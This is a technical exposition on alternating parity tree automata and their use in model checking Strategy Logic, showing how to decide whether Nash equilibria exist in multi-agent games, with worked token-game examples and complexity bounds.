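| seen | 0 | if p holds: (0, seen) ∧ (1, seen); otherwise: (0, unseen) ∧ (1, unseen) |
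| unseen | 1 | same as for *seen* |
| search | 1 | if q holds: true; otherwise: (0, search) ∨ (1, search) |
| start | 1 | the transition of *unseen* ∧ the transition of *search* |

The states *seen* and *unseen* record whether p held at the parent node. Copies in these two states spread to every branch, while a copy in *search* follows a single branch until it reaches a node where q holds.

A *run* is the tree of copies. It starts with one copy in the initial state at the root of the input, and each copy must send copies that make its transition true. The automaton accepts the input if it has a run in which every infinite branch satisfies the parity condition, meaning that the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often on the branch is even.

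As an input, take the tree in which p holds at the root and at every other even depth, and q holds only at node 01. One accepting run begins like this:

| Node | Facts | State of the copy | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | p | start | (0, seen), (1, seen), (0, search) |
| 0 | none | seen | (0, unseen), (1, unseen) |
| 0 | none | search | (1, search) |
| 1 | none | seen | (0, unseen), (1, unseen) |
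| 01 | p, q | unseen | (0, seen), (1, seen) |
| 01 | p, q | search | none, because q holds |

Two copies visit node 0, and two visit node 01. The searching copy stops at 01, so its branch of the run is finite and needs no colour check. Every other branch alternates between *seen* and *unseen* forever, so colour 0 keeps recurring and the automaton accepts.

If the searching copy had gone right at the root, it would have searched forever through a subtree without q. Its branch would have had colour 1 at every step, so the run would have failed. The odd colour stops the automaton from accepting a run that searches forever. An automaton for **F** q needs an odd colour for the same reason.

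### Acceptance as a game

We can also describe acceptance as a game between two players, unrelated to the system's agents. *The Expansion Problem for Infinite Trees* (2023) calls them Automaton and Pathfinder. A position consists of a tree node and a state. Automaton chooses a side at every "or" in the transition and Pathfinder chooses at every "and", until a single move (d, s) remains. The game continues at the child in direction d with state s. Automaton wins on reaching "true" and Pathfinder on reaching "false". If the game never ends, Automaton wins exactly when the colours satisfy the parity condition.

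In the example, Pathfinder first chooses which half of the property to test. To test the first half, Pathfinder picks a branch on which p might stop occurring. To test the second half, Pathfinder lets Automaton choose the branch, and Automaton must reach a node where q holds. So Pathfinder's choices of branch correspond to "every branch" and Automaton's to "some branch".

In auxiliary games like this one, Mogavero and colleagues call strategies *schemes* and plays *matches*, which avoids confusion with the agents' strategies and plays. A run is a scheme for Automaton, written out against all of Pathfinder's possible choices. The automaton therefore accepts a tree exactly when Automaton has a winning scheme.

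This is a parity game, and parity games are *positionally determined*, a standard result that *Lasso Games* (2026) recalls. One of the two players always has a winning scheme, and that scheme needs to look only at the current position. (That paper lets the largest recurring colour decide. Replacing each colour c by m − c, for a large enough even number m, converts one convention into the other.)

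Because schemes can be positional, two copies that reach the same node in the same state can make the same choices. If the tree has only finitely many different subtrees, the acceptance game becomes finite. The example tree has infinitely many nodes but only five different subtrees, so with four automaton states there are at most 20 positions to consider.

### Union, intersection and complement

To intersect two alternating automata, we place them side by side and add an initial state whose transition joins their two initial transitions with "and". For a union, we use "or" instead. If the two automata have n₁ and n₂ states, the result has n₁ + n₂ + 1. If their colours are numbered from the same starting point, the result has no more colours than the larger of the two colour sets. The example is an intersection in which *seen* and *unseen* form one automaton, *search* forms the other, and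 *start* is the added initial state.

The same method handles the token game's specification φ = **GF** a ∧ **GF** b, which no colouring of the game's two states can express. One copy checks **GF** a and another checks **GF** b, each with its own two states and colours 0 and 1. The intersection has five states. A nondeterministic automaton would have to track both conditions with a single copy, which generally requires pairs of states and extra memory to combine the colours.

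To complement the automaton, we swap "and" with "or" and "true" with "false" in every transition, and add 1 to every colour. In the example, the resulting automaton accepts the trees in which either some branch has p only finitely often or no node has q. The searching copy now spreads to both children and fails if it meets q. If it never meets q, colour 2 recurs forever, which satisfies the parity condition.

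The construction works because it exchanges the roles of the players. If the original automaton rejects a tree, Automaton has no winning strategy, so by determinacy Pathfinder has one. Automaton can use that same strategy to win the new game. The number of states stays the same, but a nondeterministic automaton doesn't stay nondeterministic, because the exchange turns its "or" choices into "and" requirements.

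Negating a condition by swapping "and" and "or" relies on moves that name a direction. When the tree comes from a game graph, the directions are usually the graph's states, so a different graph needs a different automaton. Laroussinie and Markey (2024), in *Arbitrary-arity Tree Automata and QCTL*, avoid this with transitions that don't name directions. Such a transition might require at least three children, two explored in state s and one in state s′, with any remaining children explored in s″. The same automaton can then read trees with any finite branching. However, negating such a condition takes more than swapping "and" and "or", and their complement construction is exponential.

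### Why projection is different

Implementing the strategy quantifier ∃x requires one more operation, called *projection*. Suppose an automaton reads trees in which each node carries an extra label, such as the action that strategy x prescribes there. Projection turns it into an automaton that reads trees without these labels and accepts a tree if there is some way to add them that makes the original automaton accept.

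Projection is easy on a nondeterministic automaton. In each transition, we replace the test of the extra label with an "or" over the label's possible values, so the automaton guesses the label. Only one copy visits each node, so the automaton makes one guess per node, and these guesses form a labelling of the whole tree.

This replacement can give a wrong answer on an alternating automaton. For example, an automaton might send two copies to the left child of the root, where the first accepts if the child has the extra label r and the second accepts if it doesn't. No tree passes both tests. After the replacement, the first copy guesses that r is present, the second guesses that r is absent, and the automaton accepts every tree.

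Akshay, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Compilation for Quantification in Alternating Automata*, give a less artificial example for infinite sequences. With different letters for the facts, their formula is

**G** (r ∧ **X** (¬r ∨ t)).

Suppose a property requires r at every step and, from the second step on, also requires ¬r or t. Since r always holds, t must hold from the second step on, and projecting r away should leave this requirement on t. The alternating automaton checks r with one copy and ¬r ∨ t with another. If each copy guesses the value of r separately, the first can guess true and the second false, so both succeed even on a sequence where t never holds.

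The careless projection may accept trees that it should reject, but it never rejects a tree that it should accept, because if a suitable labelling exists, every copy can guess the label from it. In an equilibrium check, two copies at the same history could assume different actions for the same agent, and the algorithm might report an equilibrium that no single choice of strategies produces. This happens because ∃ distributes over "or" but not over "and": ∃x (A ∧ B) requires one x that satisfies both A and B, while ∃x A ∧ ∃x B allows a different x for each.

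### Removing "and"

The standard remedy is to turn the alternating automaton into an equivalent nondeterministic one before projecting. David Muller and Paul Schupp published the construction that Mogavero and colleagues use. A version of it, which Laroussinie and Markey adapt to their own automata, has four steps:

1. At each tree node, guess one set of moves for every state of the alternating automaton. One set per state is enough, because Automaton needs only positional schemes.
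2. Instead of sending the resulting copies separately, send a single copy to each child. Its state is a set of pairs (s, s′), where each pair records that a copy in s at the parent produced a copy in s′ at the child.
3. Build a deterministic word automaton that reads the sequence of these sets along a branch of the tree, and checks that every chain of copies in it satisfies the original parity condition.
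4. Combine the two machines, and take the colours from the word automaton.

The pairs in step 2 are necessary because a set of states doesn't show which copy came from which. Suppose copies in states s and s′, with colours 0 and 1, arrive at every node of some branch, so that the set of states is always {s, s′}. If each copy in s produces one in s′ and each copy in s′ produces one in s, every chain has colour 0 infinitely often. If each copy instead produces one in its own state, one chain stays in s′ for ever, and the run fails.

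For an alternating automaton with n states and index k, Mogavero and colleagues give bounds of 2^O(k·n·log n) on the number of states in the nondeterministic automaton and O(k·n·log n) on its index. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, the bound on the number of states is n^(k·n), which is 65,536 for n = 4 and k = 2, and 10²⁰ for n = 10 and k = 2.

These are worst-case figures, and particular automata can do much better. The example has n = 4 and k = 2, but three states are enough for an equivalent nondeterministic automaton. We keep *seen* and *unseen*, and replace the other two states by an initial state *joint* with colour 1, which looks for q and keeps track of p at the same time. Write x for *seen* if p holds at the current node and for *unseen* otherwise. The transition of *joint* is

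- (0, x) ∧ (1, x), if q holds;
- ((0, joint) ∧ (1, x)) ∨ ((0, x) ∧ (1, joint)), otherwise.

The automaton continues the search in one child and sends a copy that tracks only p to the other. During the search, it doesn't need to record whether p held, because a finite prefix of a path doesn't affect whether p occurs infinitely often.

Akshay and colleagues try to avoid the full conversion. Their algorithm finds the states whose copies could make conflicting guesses about the quantified fact, and merges only those. This produces an alternating automaton in which each state's transition can be projected separately. In their tests on formulas with quantified facts, a prototype ran significantly faster than two existing solvers. The algorithm covers automata on infinite sequences without a real acceptance condition, where a run fails only by reaching "false". The equilibrium check needs parity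 conditions and trees, and extending the algorithm to handle them would be separate work.

### Testing for emptiness

The last operation tests whether an automaton accepts any tree. For a nondeterministic automaton, this is again a parity game, but there is no input tree, so Automaton also chooses the letters. At a state s, Automaton picks a letter and one of the options in the transition. Pathfinder then picks a direction, and the game continues from the state that the chosen option sends in that direction. The automaton accepts some tree exactly when Automaton wins from the initial state.

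This game would be unsound on an alternating automaton because, as before, two copies of the automaton at the same node could receive different letters. Testing emptiness in effect projects away the entire label.

A simple recursive method for solving parity games starts with the smallest colour in the game. It works backwards from the positions of that colour to compute their *attractor*, the set of positions from which the player favoured by the colour can force a visit to it. It then removes the attractor and solves the rest of the game, which has fewer colours, in the same way.

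If the opponent wins nowhere in the smaller game, the first player wins everywhere in the full game. The first player can make a match that keeps returning to the attractor visit the favourable colour infinitely often, and can win a match that eventually stays outside the attractor by playing as in the smaller game. If the opponent wins from some positions in the smaller game, the opponent also wins from them in the full game, because the first player can't move from them into the attractor. We then remove all positions from which the opponent can force a visit to these winning positions, and repeat the procedure on what remains.

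In the three-state example, *seen* has the smallest colour, 0. From *joint*, Automaton can choose a letter with both p and q, and from the other two states it can choose a letter with p. Whichever direction Pathfinder picks, the next state is *seen*. The attractor therefore contains all three states, and Automaton wins. If we forbid letters that contain q, Pathfinder can follow the search from *joint* for ever. The match then has only colour 1, so Pathfinder wins and the automaton accepts no tree.

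A positive answer comes with an accepted tree. A positional scheme describes this tree by choosing one letter and one option per state, so the tree has at most as many different subtrees as the automaton has states. In this example, the tree has p and q at the root and p alone everywhere else. When the labels are actions, such a finite description gives the agents' strategies as finite-state machines.

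The positional scheme is also a short proof of the answer. Once we fix the winner's choices, only the loser's remain, and an algorithm can quickly check that none of the remaining cycles favours the loser. Parity games therefore have short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. According to *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025), Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time, which is equivalent to asking whether emptiness of nondeterministic parity tree automata can be decided in polynomial time.

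*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, two opponents move in turn, and chance decides some of the steps. Known polynomial-time reductions turn every parity game into such a game, so the algorithm also solves parity games in polynomial time.

Mogavero and colleagues had relied on an older bound of O(N^h) for testing the emptiness of an automaton with N states and index h. For a fixed alphabet and a fixed number of directions, this bound gives 2^O(m²) for an alternating automaton, where m = k·n·log n is the quantity in the nondeterminisation bound. A polynomial-time algorithm reduces this to 2^O(m). The remaining exponential comes from nondeterminisation, which removes "and" before the parity game is solved.

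## Turning the equilibrium condition into a tree automaton

The E-Nash formula is true if the agents have strategies, one each, that form a Nash equilibrium whose outcome satisfies φ. To test this, we write the strategies as labels on a tree and build an automaton that accepts exactly the trees whose labels meet both conditions. In *Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman used tree automata that recognise sets of strategies to decide their two-player logic. Mogavero and colleagues translate every formula of the larger logic into an automaton, operator by operator. For Nash equilibrium alone, a more direct construction is small enough to carry out by hand on the token game.

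### Strategies as a labelled tree

The strategy tree has one node for each history of the game, and its directions are the game's states. The root is the history that contains only the starting state, and moving in direction s appends s to the history. In the encoding by Mogavero and colleagues, the label of a node h has two parts:

- the action that each strategy under discussion prescribes after h;
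- the last state of h.

Each choice of strategies produces exactly one such tree, and we can read the strategies back from the labels.

We write τ(s, c) for the state that follows s when the agents play the joint action c. If a node's label gives state s and joint action c, all agents follow their strategies at that node exactly when the play continues in direction τ(s, c). Always taking this direction from the root gives a single branch, the outcome, which Fisman and colleagues call the obedient path. On every other branch, some agent departs from its strategy at some step.

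In the token game only the owner of the current state has a choice, so one action per node is enough. These are the first three levels of the tree for "always pass", with stars on the outcome:

```
a: pass *
├── aa: pass
│   ├── aaa: pass
│   └── aab: pass
└── ab: pass *
    ├── aba: pass *
    └── abb: pass
```

If agent 1 always keeps the token and agent 2 would always pass it, the tree is:

```
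a: keep *
├── aa: keep *
│   ├── aaa: keep *
│   └── aab: pass
└── ab: pass
    ├── aba: keep
    └── abb: pass
```

The second tree also has a label at node ab, which the token reaches only if agent 1 deviates.

The choice of directions also determines what strategies can observe. When the directions are states, two histories with the same sequence of states are the same node and have the same label. So in the three-player example with the merged state, player 3 has only one action there, regardless of who caused the detour. Fisman and colleagues start from goals without a game graph and use joint actions as directions, so their strategies observe actions. For a given system, they suggest directions that combine a state with a joint action.

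### The construction, operator by operator

Mogavero and colleagues build the automaton from the innermost subformulas outwards. We first replace every ∀x ψ with ¬∃x ¬ψ, so that only existential quantifiers remain. In the cases below, "the next node" means the child in direction τ(s, c), where s and c come from the current label.

- **A basic fact p.** The automaton has one state. Its transition is "true" if p holds in the state named by the label, and "false" otherwise.
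- **¬ψ.** We complement the automaton for ψ, which keeps its states and adds 1 to their colours.
- **ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ and ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂.** We take the intersection or the union of the two automata, which adds one initial state.
- **X ψ.** A new initial state sends one copy to the next node, where it starts the automaton for ψ.
- **ψ₁ U ψ₂.** This formula is equivalent to ψ₂ ∨ (ψ₁ ∧ **X**(ψ₁ **U** ψ₂)). A new initial state therefore either starts the automaton for ψ₂, or starts the one for ψ₁ and also sends a copy of itself to the next node. It gets an odd colour, which rules out postponing ψ₂ for ever.
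- **(i, x) ψ.** The states stay the same. Wherever the automaton for ψ looks up the action of agent i, the new one looks up the action of x.
- **∃x ψ.** We nondeterminise the automaton for ψ and then project x away.

Every case except the last adds at most one state to what is already there. Take agent 2's goal **GF** b, which we can write as ¬**F**¬**F** b. The formula **F** b is an until formula, and its automaton needs one state to search for b. After the remaining three steps (a negation, another **F** and a second negation), and without states that can no longer be reached, the automaton has two states:

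| State | Colour | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| always | 2 | (next node, always) ∧ the transition of *search* |
| search | 3 | if b holds: true; otherwise: (next node, search) |

One copy stays in *always*, follows the outcome forever and starts a new search for b at every node. A search that never finds b keeps colour 3 forever, so the run fails. If b occurs infinitely often, every search ends, and only the copy in *always* continues forever, with colour 2.

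The equilibrium condition for agent 2 is ∃y (2, y) **GF** b → **GF** b. As we assemble the E-Nash formula around it, the actions on the labels change:

| Formula | Actions on the labels |
|---|---|
| **GF** b | agent 1, agent 2 |
| (2, y) **GF** b | agent 1, y |
| ∃y (2, y) **GF** b | agent 1 |
| ∃y (2, y) **GF** b → **GF** b | agent 1, agent 2 |
| (1, x₁)(2, x₂)(ψ_NE ∧ φ) | x₁, x₂ |
| ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (1, x₁)(2, x₂)(ψ_NE ∧ φ) | none |

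The first nondeterminisation is in the third row. After it, one copy of the automaton follows the play produced by agent 1's strategy and y, and the automaton accepts anything on the other branches. Projection then lets it guess y's action whenever agent 2 has the token, so it effectively guesses one play that agent 1's strategy allows and checks that b recurs on it.

To handle the implication in the fourth row, we complement this nondeterministic automaton, which makes it alternating again. We therefore have to nondeterminise a second time before we can handle the quantifiers over x₁ and x₂. Projection keeps the automaton nondeterministic, so we can then remove x₁ and x₂ one after the other without converting it again.

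### Tying the tree to the game

At the end, the labels contain only the current state. This leaves one tree, in which each node is labeled with the last state of its history. The formula holds in the game exactly when the automaton accepts this tree.

An emptiness test is slightly different because it looks for any tree the automaton accepts, whatever its labels. Suppose we want to know whether the agents have strategies for which **G** b holds. They don't, because the token starts at a. But the automaton would accept a tree with the state label b on every node, including the root. A plain emptiness test would therefore find an accepted tree, even though that tree doesn't describe the token game.

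To exclude such trees, Mogavero and colleagues make the automaton store the direction of its last move and use that direction in place of the state label. At the root, it uses the starting state. This multiplies the number of automaton states by the number of game states, which is two in the token game. The resulting automaton accepts some tree exactly when the formula holds in the game.

If we also want the strategies, we can test emptiness before projecting away x₁ to xₙ. The labels of the accepted tree then describe an equilibrium. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, note that the model-checking algorithm for Strategy Logic can return these strategies as finite-state machines.

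### The direct construction

We can skip the inner nondeterminisation by considering which branches of the tree a deviation can produce. If the strategies of all agents except i are fixed, each strategy for i produces one play, which is a branch of the tree. At each node of this branch, the other agents take the actions on the label and agent i takes any available action. Conversely, every branch of this kind is the play of some strategy for i, because the branch passes through each history only once and so a strategy can prescribe the required action at each node without contradiction.

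The condition "for all strategies y of agent i, γᵢ fails" is therefore equivalent to "γᵢ fails on every branch that varies only agent i's actions". An alternating automaton can check this with "and" moves. At a node with state s and joint action c, it sends a copy in direction τ(s, c′) for every c′ that differs from c at most in agent i's action.

The strategy y never appears on the labels, so the construction doesn't need to project it away. The copies don't have to use the same deviation, because each tests a different one and all the deviations must fail. This shortcut depends on y being used in only one play. If a formula used the same y against two different strategies of the other agents, the two plays could share a history, and y would have to prescribe the same action there for both.

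The whole automaton starts with one choice for every agent i:

- **wins i**: send one copy along the outcome and check that γᵢ holds;
- **fails i**: send copies along all actions of agent i, with the other agents' actions fixed, and check that γᵢ fails on every branch.

The automaton joins each agent's two checks with "or" and the results for different agents with "and". For E-Nash, one more copy of the automaton follows the outcome and checks φ. An agent's two checks can't both succeed, because *fails i* also covers the branch on which agent i doesn't deviate.

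Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, use this idea but choose the set W of winners before building the automata. For each possible W, one automaton checks whether exactly the agents in W reach their goals on the outcome. For each agent outside W, a universal automaton checks whether all of that agent's deviations fail. An equilibrium with winners W exists exactly when all of these automata accept a common tree. A designer can therefore also ask for an equilibrium in which particular agents win.

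Each of these automata needs a word automaton for a goal or its negation. A nondeterministic one suffices for *wins i*, because a single copy follows a single branch. It does not suffice for *fails i*, because branches that share a prefix also share the guesses made on it. For example, the formula **XX** a ∨ **XX** b is true on every play of the token game, since the token's position always satisfies a or b. A nondeterministic word automaton may guess at the first step which disjunct will hold. If two branches separate only at the second step, one to a and the other to b, they share this guess, and the automaton rejects one of them even though both satisfy the formula.

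A universal automaton avoids the problem because it never guesses. We obtain one for ¬γᵢ by building a nondeterministic automaton for γᵢ and complementing it by swapping "or" and "and". The universal automaton then runs on all of agent i's branches at once. Mogavero and colleagues use the same method elsewhere to obtain a universal automaton for a temporal goal.

### The automaton for the token game

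The goals **GF** a and **GF** b depend only on which positions the token visits infinitely often, so each check needs just two automaton states, one for when the token is at a and one for when it is at b.

| Check | Colour at a | Colour at b | Copies sent from a | Copies sent from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wins 1 | 0 | 1 | to the child that agent 1's action selects | to the child that agent 2's action selects |
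| wins 2 | 1 | 0 | to the child that agent 1's action selects | to the child that agent 2's action selects |
| fails 1 | 1 | 2 | to both children | to the child that agent 2's action selects |
| fails 2 | 2 | 1 | to the child that agent 1's action selects | to both children |

We add an initial state with the transition (wins 1 ∨ fails 1) ∧ (wins 2 ∨ fails 2), where each name stands for that check's transition at the root. The automaton has nine states and three colours. It tests only for equilibrium, and we handle φ separately.

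If both agents always pass, the outcome alternates between a and b, and the automaton chooses *wins 1* and *wins 2*. It sends both copies from the root to ab, then to aba, and so on. The copy for agent 1 visits colours 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the copy for agent 2 visits colours 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Both visit colour 0 infinitely often, so the automaton accepts. Always passing is an equilibrium, and φ holds on its outcome.

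**Agent 1 always keeps the token**, so it stays at a. *Wins 1* succeeds with colour 0 at every node, but *wins 2* would have colour 1 forever, so the automaton has to choose *fails 2*. That check sends copies to both children only when agent 2 has the token, which never happens. From the root it sends one copy to aa, then one to aaa, and so on, always with colour 2. The automaton accepts this tree too, but φ fails because the token never reaches b. No copy visits ab or anything below it, so the protocol would still be an equilibrium however we changed agent 2's strategy there.

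**Agent 1 always passes and agent 2 always keeps.** The tree for this protocol is:

```
a: pass *
├── aa: pass
│   ├── aaa: pass
│   └── aab: keep
└── ab: keep *
    ├── aba: pass
    └── abb: keep *
```

*Wins 2* succeeds because the token stays at b after the first step. *Wins 1* fails, since its copy has colour 1 from ab onwards. The only remaining option for agent 1 is *fails 1*, which sends these copies:

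| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | aa and ab | agent 1 could keep or pass |
| aa | aaa and aab | agent 1 could keep or pass |
| ab | abb | agent 2's label says keep |

The copies that go through ab have colour 2 for ever, so agent 1 gains nothing by passing at the start. But the branch a, aa, aaa, … has colour 1 for ever, and one failing branch is enough for the automaton to reject the tree. This branch is the profitable deviation, in which agent 1 keeps the token from the start.

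In the token game, *fails 1* never succeeds, and *fails 2* succeeds only when there is no deviation to explore. The stricter two-peer network, in which a peer either uploads or downloads at each step, gives a more interesting example when both peers always download. Peer 0's check, *fails 0*, sends two copies from every node, one for uploading and one for downloading, so there are 2ᵈ copies after d steps. Peer 1's label is "download" at all of these nodes, so peer 0 never receives anything on any branch and the check succeeds.

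In the other protocol with this outcome, peer 1 switches to uploading forever once peer 0 uploads. The labels along the outcome are the same as before, but the copy that follows an upload by peer 0 reaches a node where peer 1's label is "upload". If peer 0 downloads from there on, it reaches its goal, so *fails 0* no longer succeeds. The automaton distinguishes the two protocols by labels that only the deviating copies read.

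Returning to the token game, we can sort its equilibria by their winners, as Kupferman and Shenwald do:

| Winners | Checks | Accepted trees |
|---|---|---|
| both agents | wins 1 and wins 2 | the outcome visits a and b infinitely often |
| agent 1 only | wins 1 and fails 2 | the outcome stays at a |
| agent 2 only | fails 1 and wins 2 | none |
| neither | fails 1 and fails 2 | none |

These outcomes match the earlier analysis by hand. All trees in the first row satisfy φ and all trees in the second violate it, so E-Nash holds and A-Nash fails.

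We can also build an automaton that reads plays instead of trees of strategies. *Iterated Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2017) does this for goals that an agent reaches within finitely many steps. For each losing agent, it describes the trees in which the other agents' strategies defeat that agent, then turns this description into a word automaton for the branches of those trees. Combining these automata with automata for the winners' goals, over all sets of winners, gives a word automaton that accepts exactly the equilibrium outcomes.

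This construction uses a separate tree for each loser, which is safe in its setting because the players see every joint action and therefore know who deviated. In the three-player game with the merged state, separate trees would give a wrong answer. Player 3 could act against player 1 at the merged state in one tree and against player 2 in another, but a strategy that observes only states can act against only one of them there. The direct tree automaton avoids this error because its copies for players 1 and 2 read the same label at the same node.

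### Counting the states

If an agent's goal has length n, the standard translation from LTL produces a nondeterministic word automaton with up to 2^O(n) states, which is the first exponential. Complementing this automaton to get a universal one adds no states, and neither does sending its copies along all of the agent's actions. But before we can test for emptiness, we have to remove the "and" moves by nondeterminising the automaton. This step is exponential in the number of states, so it adds a second exponential.

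To see how fast the numbers grow, take 2ⁿ states for the word automaton and two colours, and ignore the constants in the bound for nondeterminisation given earlier. N states then become N^(2N):

| n | Word automaton, N = 2ⁿ | After nondeterminisation, N^(2N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 16 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 5 | 32 | about 2 × 10⁹⁶ |

The game graph doesn't cause the same growth. In the construction by Kupferman and Shenwald, a state of the universal automaton is a pair of a game state and a state of the word automaton. All copies at the same tree node have the same game state, because it is the direction in which they have just moved. The nondeterministic automaton can therefore store the game state once and apply the exponential construction only to the word automaton's states, whereas naive nondeterminisation would be exponential in the number of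 pairs. Doubling the size of the game roughly doubles the size of this part of the automaton instead of squaring it.

Combining the universal automata with the one for the winners is difficult because the conversion used guarantees only that the new automaton accepts some tree if the old one does. It may lose every tree that the winners' automaton also accepts. Kupferman and Shenwald solve this by making the conversion preserve the trees of all finite machines up to a chosen size, which they set large enough for the intersection of all the automata.

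Not every formula causes both exponential blowups. Kupferman and Shenwald study games in which the designer controls one agent, and the equilibrium must satisfy that agent's goal. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the game graph, singly exponential in the controlled agent's goal and doubly exponential in the other agents' goals. We can put E-Nash in this form by adding a controlled agent that has the goal φ and only one available action. Lengthening φ therefore increases the running time much less than lengthening another agent's goal. The automaton for φ needs only one copy on one branch, so it is nondeterministic from the start. The other agents' goals take more time because any of those agents might lose, and the automaton must check a loser's deviations.

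Trying every set of winners means checking 2ᵏ sets for k agents, or 1,024 for ten. The single automaton with an "or" for each agent avoids this enumeration, but nondeterminisation must then handle the checks for all agents together.

The operator-by-operator construction is also doubly exponential, but its exponentials arise at different steps. Its automaton for a temporal goal has only about as many states as the goal has operators. The first exponential arises when the construction nondeterminises for the deviation y, and the second when it does so for the strategies x₁ to xₙ. Kupferman and colleagues use this method for games in which each state is an assignment of truth values to variables, so the graph is exponentially larger than its description. The total time remains doubly exponential because the method is polynomial in the size of the graph. The same holds for games described by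 reactive modules.

For the token game these worst cases are far from what is needed. With nine states and three colours, the bound for nondeterminisation is 9²⁷, or about 6 × 10²⁵ states. The following automaton has six states and accepts the same trees, as long as their state labels match their histories:

| State | Colour | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | the transition of *stay* ∨ the transition of *round* |
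| stay | 0 | if the label is "a: keep": *stay* to the selected child; otherwise: false |
| round | 0 | at a: *need b* to the selected child; at b: *need a* to the selected child |
| need a | 1 | same as for *round* |
| need b | 1 | at b: *round* to the selected child; at a: *need b* to the selected child |
| free | 0 | *free* to both children |

The selected child is the one the labelled action leads to. The other child always receives *free*, which accepts everything. The state *stay* handles the equilibria in which the token never leaves a. The other three states on the outcome handle those in which both agents win. In these states, the automaton checks for a, then for b, and returns to *round* each time it has found both.

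For E-Nash with φ, we remove the option *stay*, since φ fails on its outcomes. In the emptiness game, Automaton can choose the label "pass" at both a and b. The state on the outcome then alternates between *need b* and *round*, so colour 0 recurs and Automaton wins. The chosen labels give an equilibrium in which both agents always pass. For A-Nash, we use ¬φ and keep only *stay*. Automaton wins by choosing "keep" at a, which gives a counterexample to A-Nash.

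## What each quantifier alternation costs

When we translate the E-Nash formula operator by operator, we convert an alternating automaton to a nondeterministic one twice, regardless of the number of agents. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" adds another such conversion, which can make the automaton exponentially larger.

### One exponential per switch

In a game with two agents, let ψ be a temporal formula and let β stand for the bindings (1, x)(2, y). For ∃x ∃y β ψ, we nondeterminise the automaton for β ψ once and then project away y and x. We would also need to nondeterminise only once for twenty ∃ quantifiers in a row.

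For ∃x ∀y β ψ, we rewrite ∀y as ¬∃y ¬ and work outwards:

1. Complement the automaton for β ψ.
2. Nondeterminise it (first exponential).
3. Project y away.
4. Complement the result, which makes it alternating again.
5. Nondeterminise it again (second exponential).
6. Project x away.

Each quantifier alternation puts a complement between two projections, and we have to make the automaton nondeterministic again before the second projection. The same happens with automata on infinite sequences. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021) recall in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* that converting an alternating parity word automaton with n states to a nondeterministic one can take 2^O(n) states, while complementing the alternating automaton takes at most O(n²).

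A formula with k switches therefore needs k + 1 nondeterminisations. A negation at the front adds none, because we can leave out the last complement and reverse the final answer instead, so ∀x ∃y needs no more than ∃x ∀y. If each nondeterminisation turned n states into 2ⁿ, an automaton with four states would have 16 after the first and 65,536 after the second. After the third, the number of states would have 19,729 digits.

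### Bounds for full Strategy Logic

Mogavero and colleagues prove that model checking Strategy Logic is PTIME-complete in the size of the game when the formula is fixed. The problem is non-elementary in the length of the formula. Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, describe it as complete for TOWER, a class of problems whose time bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input.

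For a large fragment called the *nested-goal* fragment, the alternation number k determines the height of the tower of exponentials. Quantifiers in this fragment are grouped into blocks, and each block covers all the strategies used in the part of the formula after it. The lower bounds below are on memory. EXPSPACE allows memory 2^p(n) for some polynomial p, and k-EXPSPACE allows a tower of k exponentials.

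| Alternation number | Time that is always enough | At least as hard as every problem in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| 1 | 2EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |
| 2 | 3EXPTIME | 2-EXPSPACE |
| k | (k + 1)-EXPTIME | k-EXPSPACE |

The two bounds are close, since every problem in k-EXPSPACE is also in (k + 1)-EXPTIME.

The hardness proof uses quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL), which is LTL with quantifiers over basic facts. The formula ∃q ψ means that we can choose whether q is true at each point in time so that ψ holds. Sistla, Vardi and Wolper showed in 1987 that satisfiability for QPTL formulas with alternation number k is k-EXPSPACE-hard. Mogavero and colleagues translate these formulas into Strategy Logic over a tiny game.

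The game has one agent and two states, *off* and *on*, and starts at *off*. At each step the agent picks the next state, and the fact p holds only at *on*. Fix one play of this game. After each finite part of that play, a strategy x picks *off* or *on*, so along the play it produces an infinite sequence of two values. Such a sequence can represent the truth values of q over time. The translation replaces

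- ∃q with ∃x, and ∀q with ∀x;
- each occurrence of q with (1, x) **X** p, which is true if x would pick *on* now.

For example, the QPTL formula ∃q (q ∧ **G** (q ↔ **X** ¬q)) says that some q is true at the start and then alternates. Its translation is

∃x ( (1, x) **X** p ∧ **G** ( (1, x) **X** p ↔ **X** ¬(1, x) **X** p ) ).

An outer quantifier gives the agent some strategy z, which produces the main play. The binding (1, x) applies only inside its own subformula, which is evaluated one step ahead under x, while the outer temporal operators continue along the play of z. Since x can pick either state after each history of that play, it can represent any sequence of truth values.

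The translation from QPTL preserves the number of quantifier alternations, so QPTL's hardness carries over. It uses the same game for every formula, so a problem in this logic can be extremely hard even with no opponent and a small state space. A polynomial-time algorithm for the parity game at the end of the check can't remove the tower of exponentials.

### Why E-Nash and A-Nash need only two exponentials

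We can move all quantifiers of the E-Nash formula to the front. Let β now bind every agent i to xᵢ, and let βᵢ be the same except that agent i plays yᵢ. The formula becomes

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ( β φ ∧ ⋀ᵢ (βᵢ γᵢ → β γᵢ) ).

The formula for E-Nash has one quantifier alternation, so the bound for k = 1 puts E-Nash in 2EXPTIME, regardless of the number of agents. By duality, A-Nash is also in 2EXPTIME. The direct tree automaton construction, which handles deviations by branching, gives the same bound using one nondeterminisation and the exponential translation of the LTL goals.

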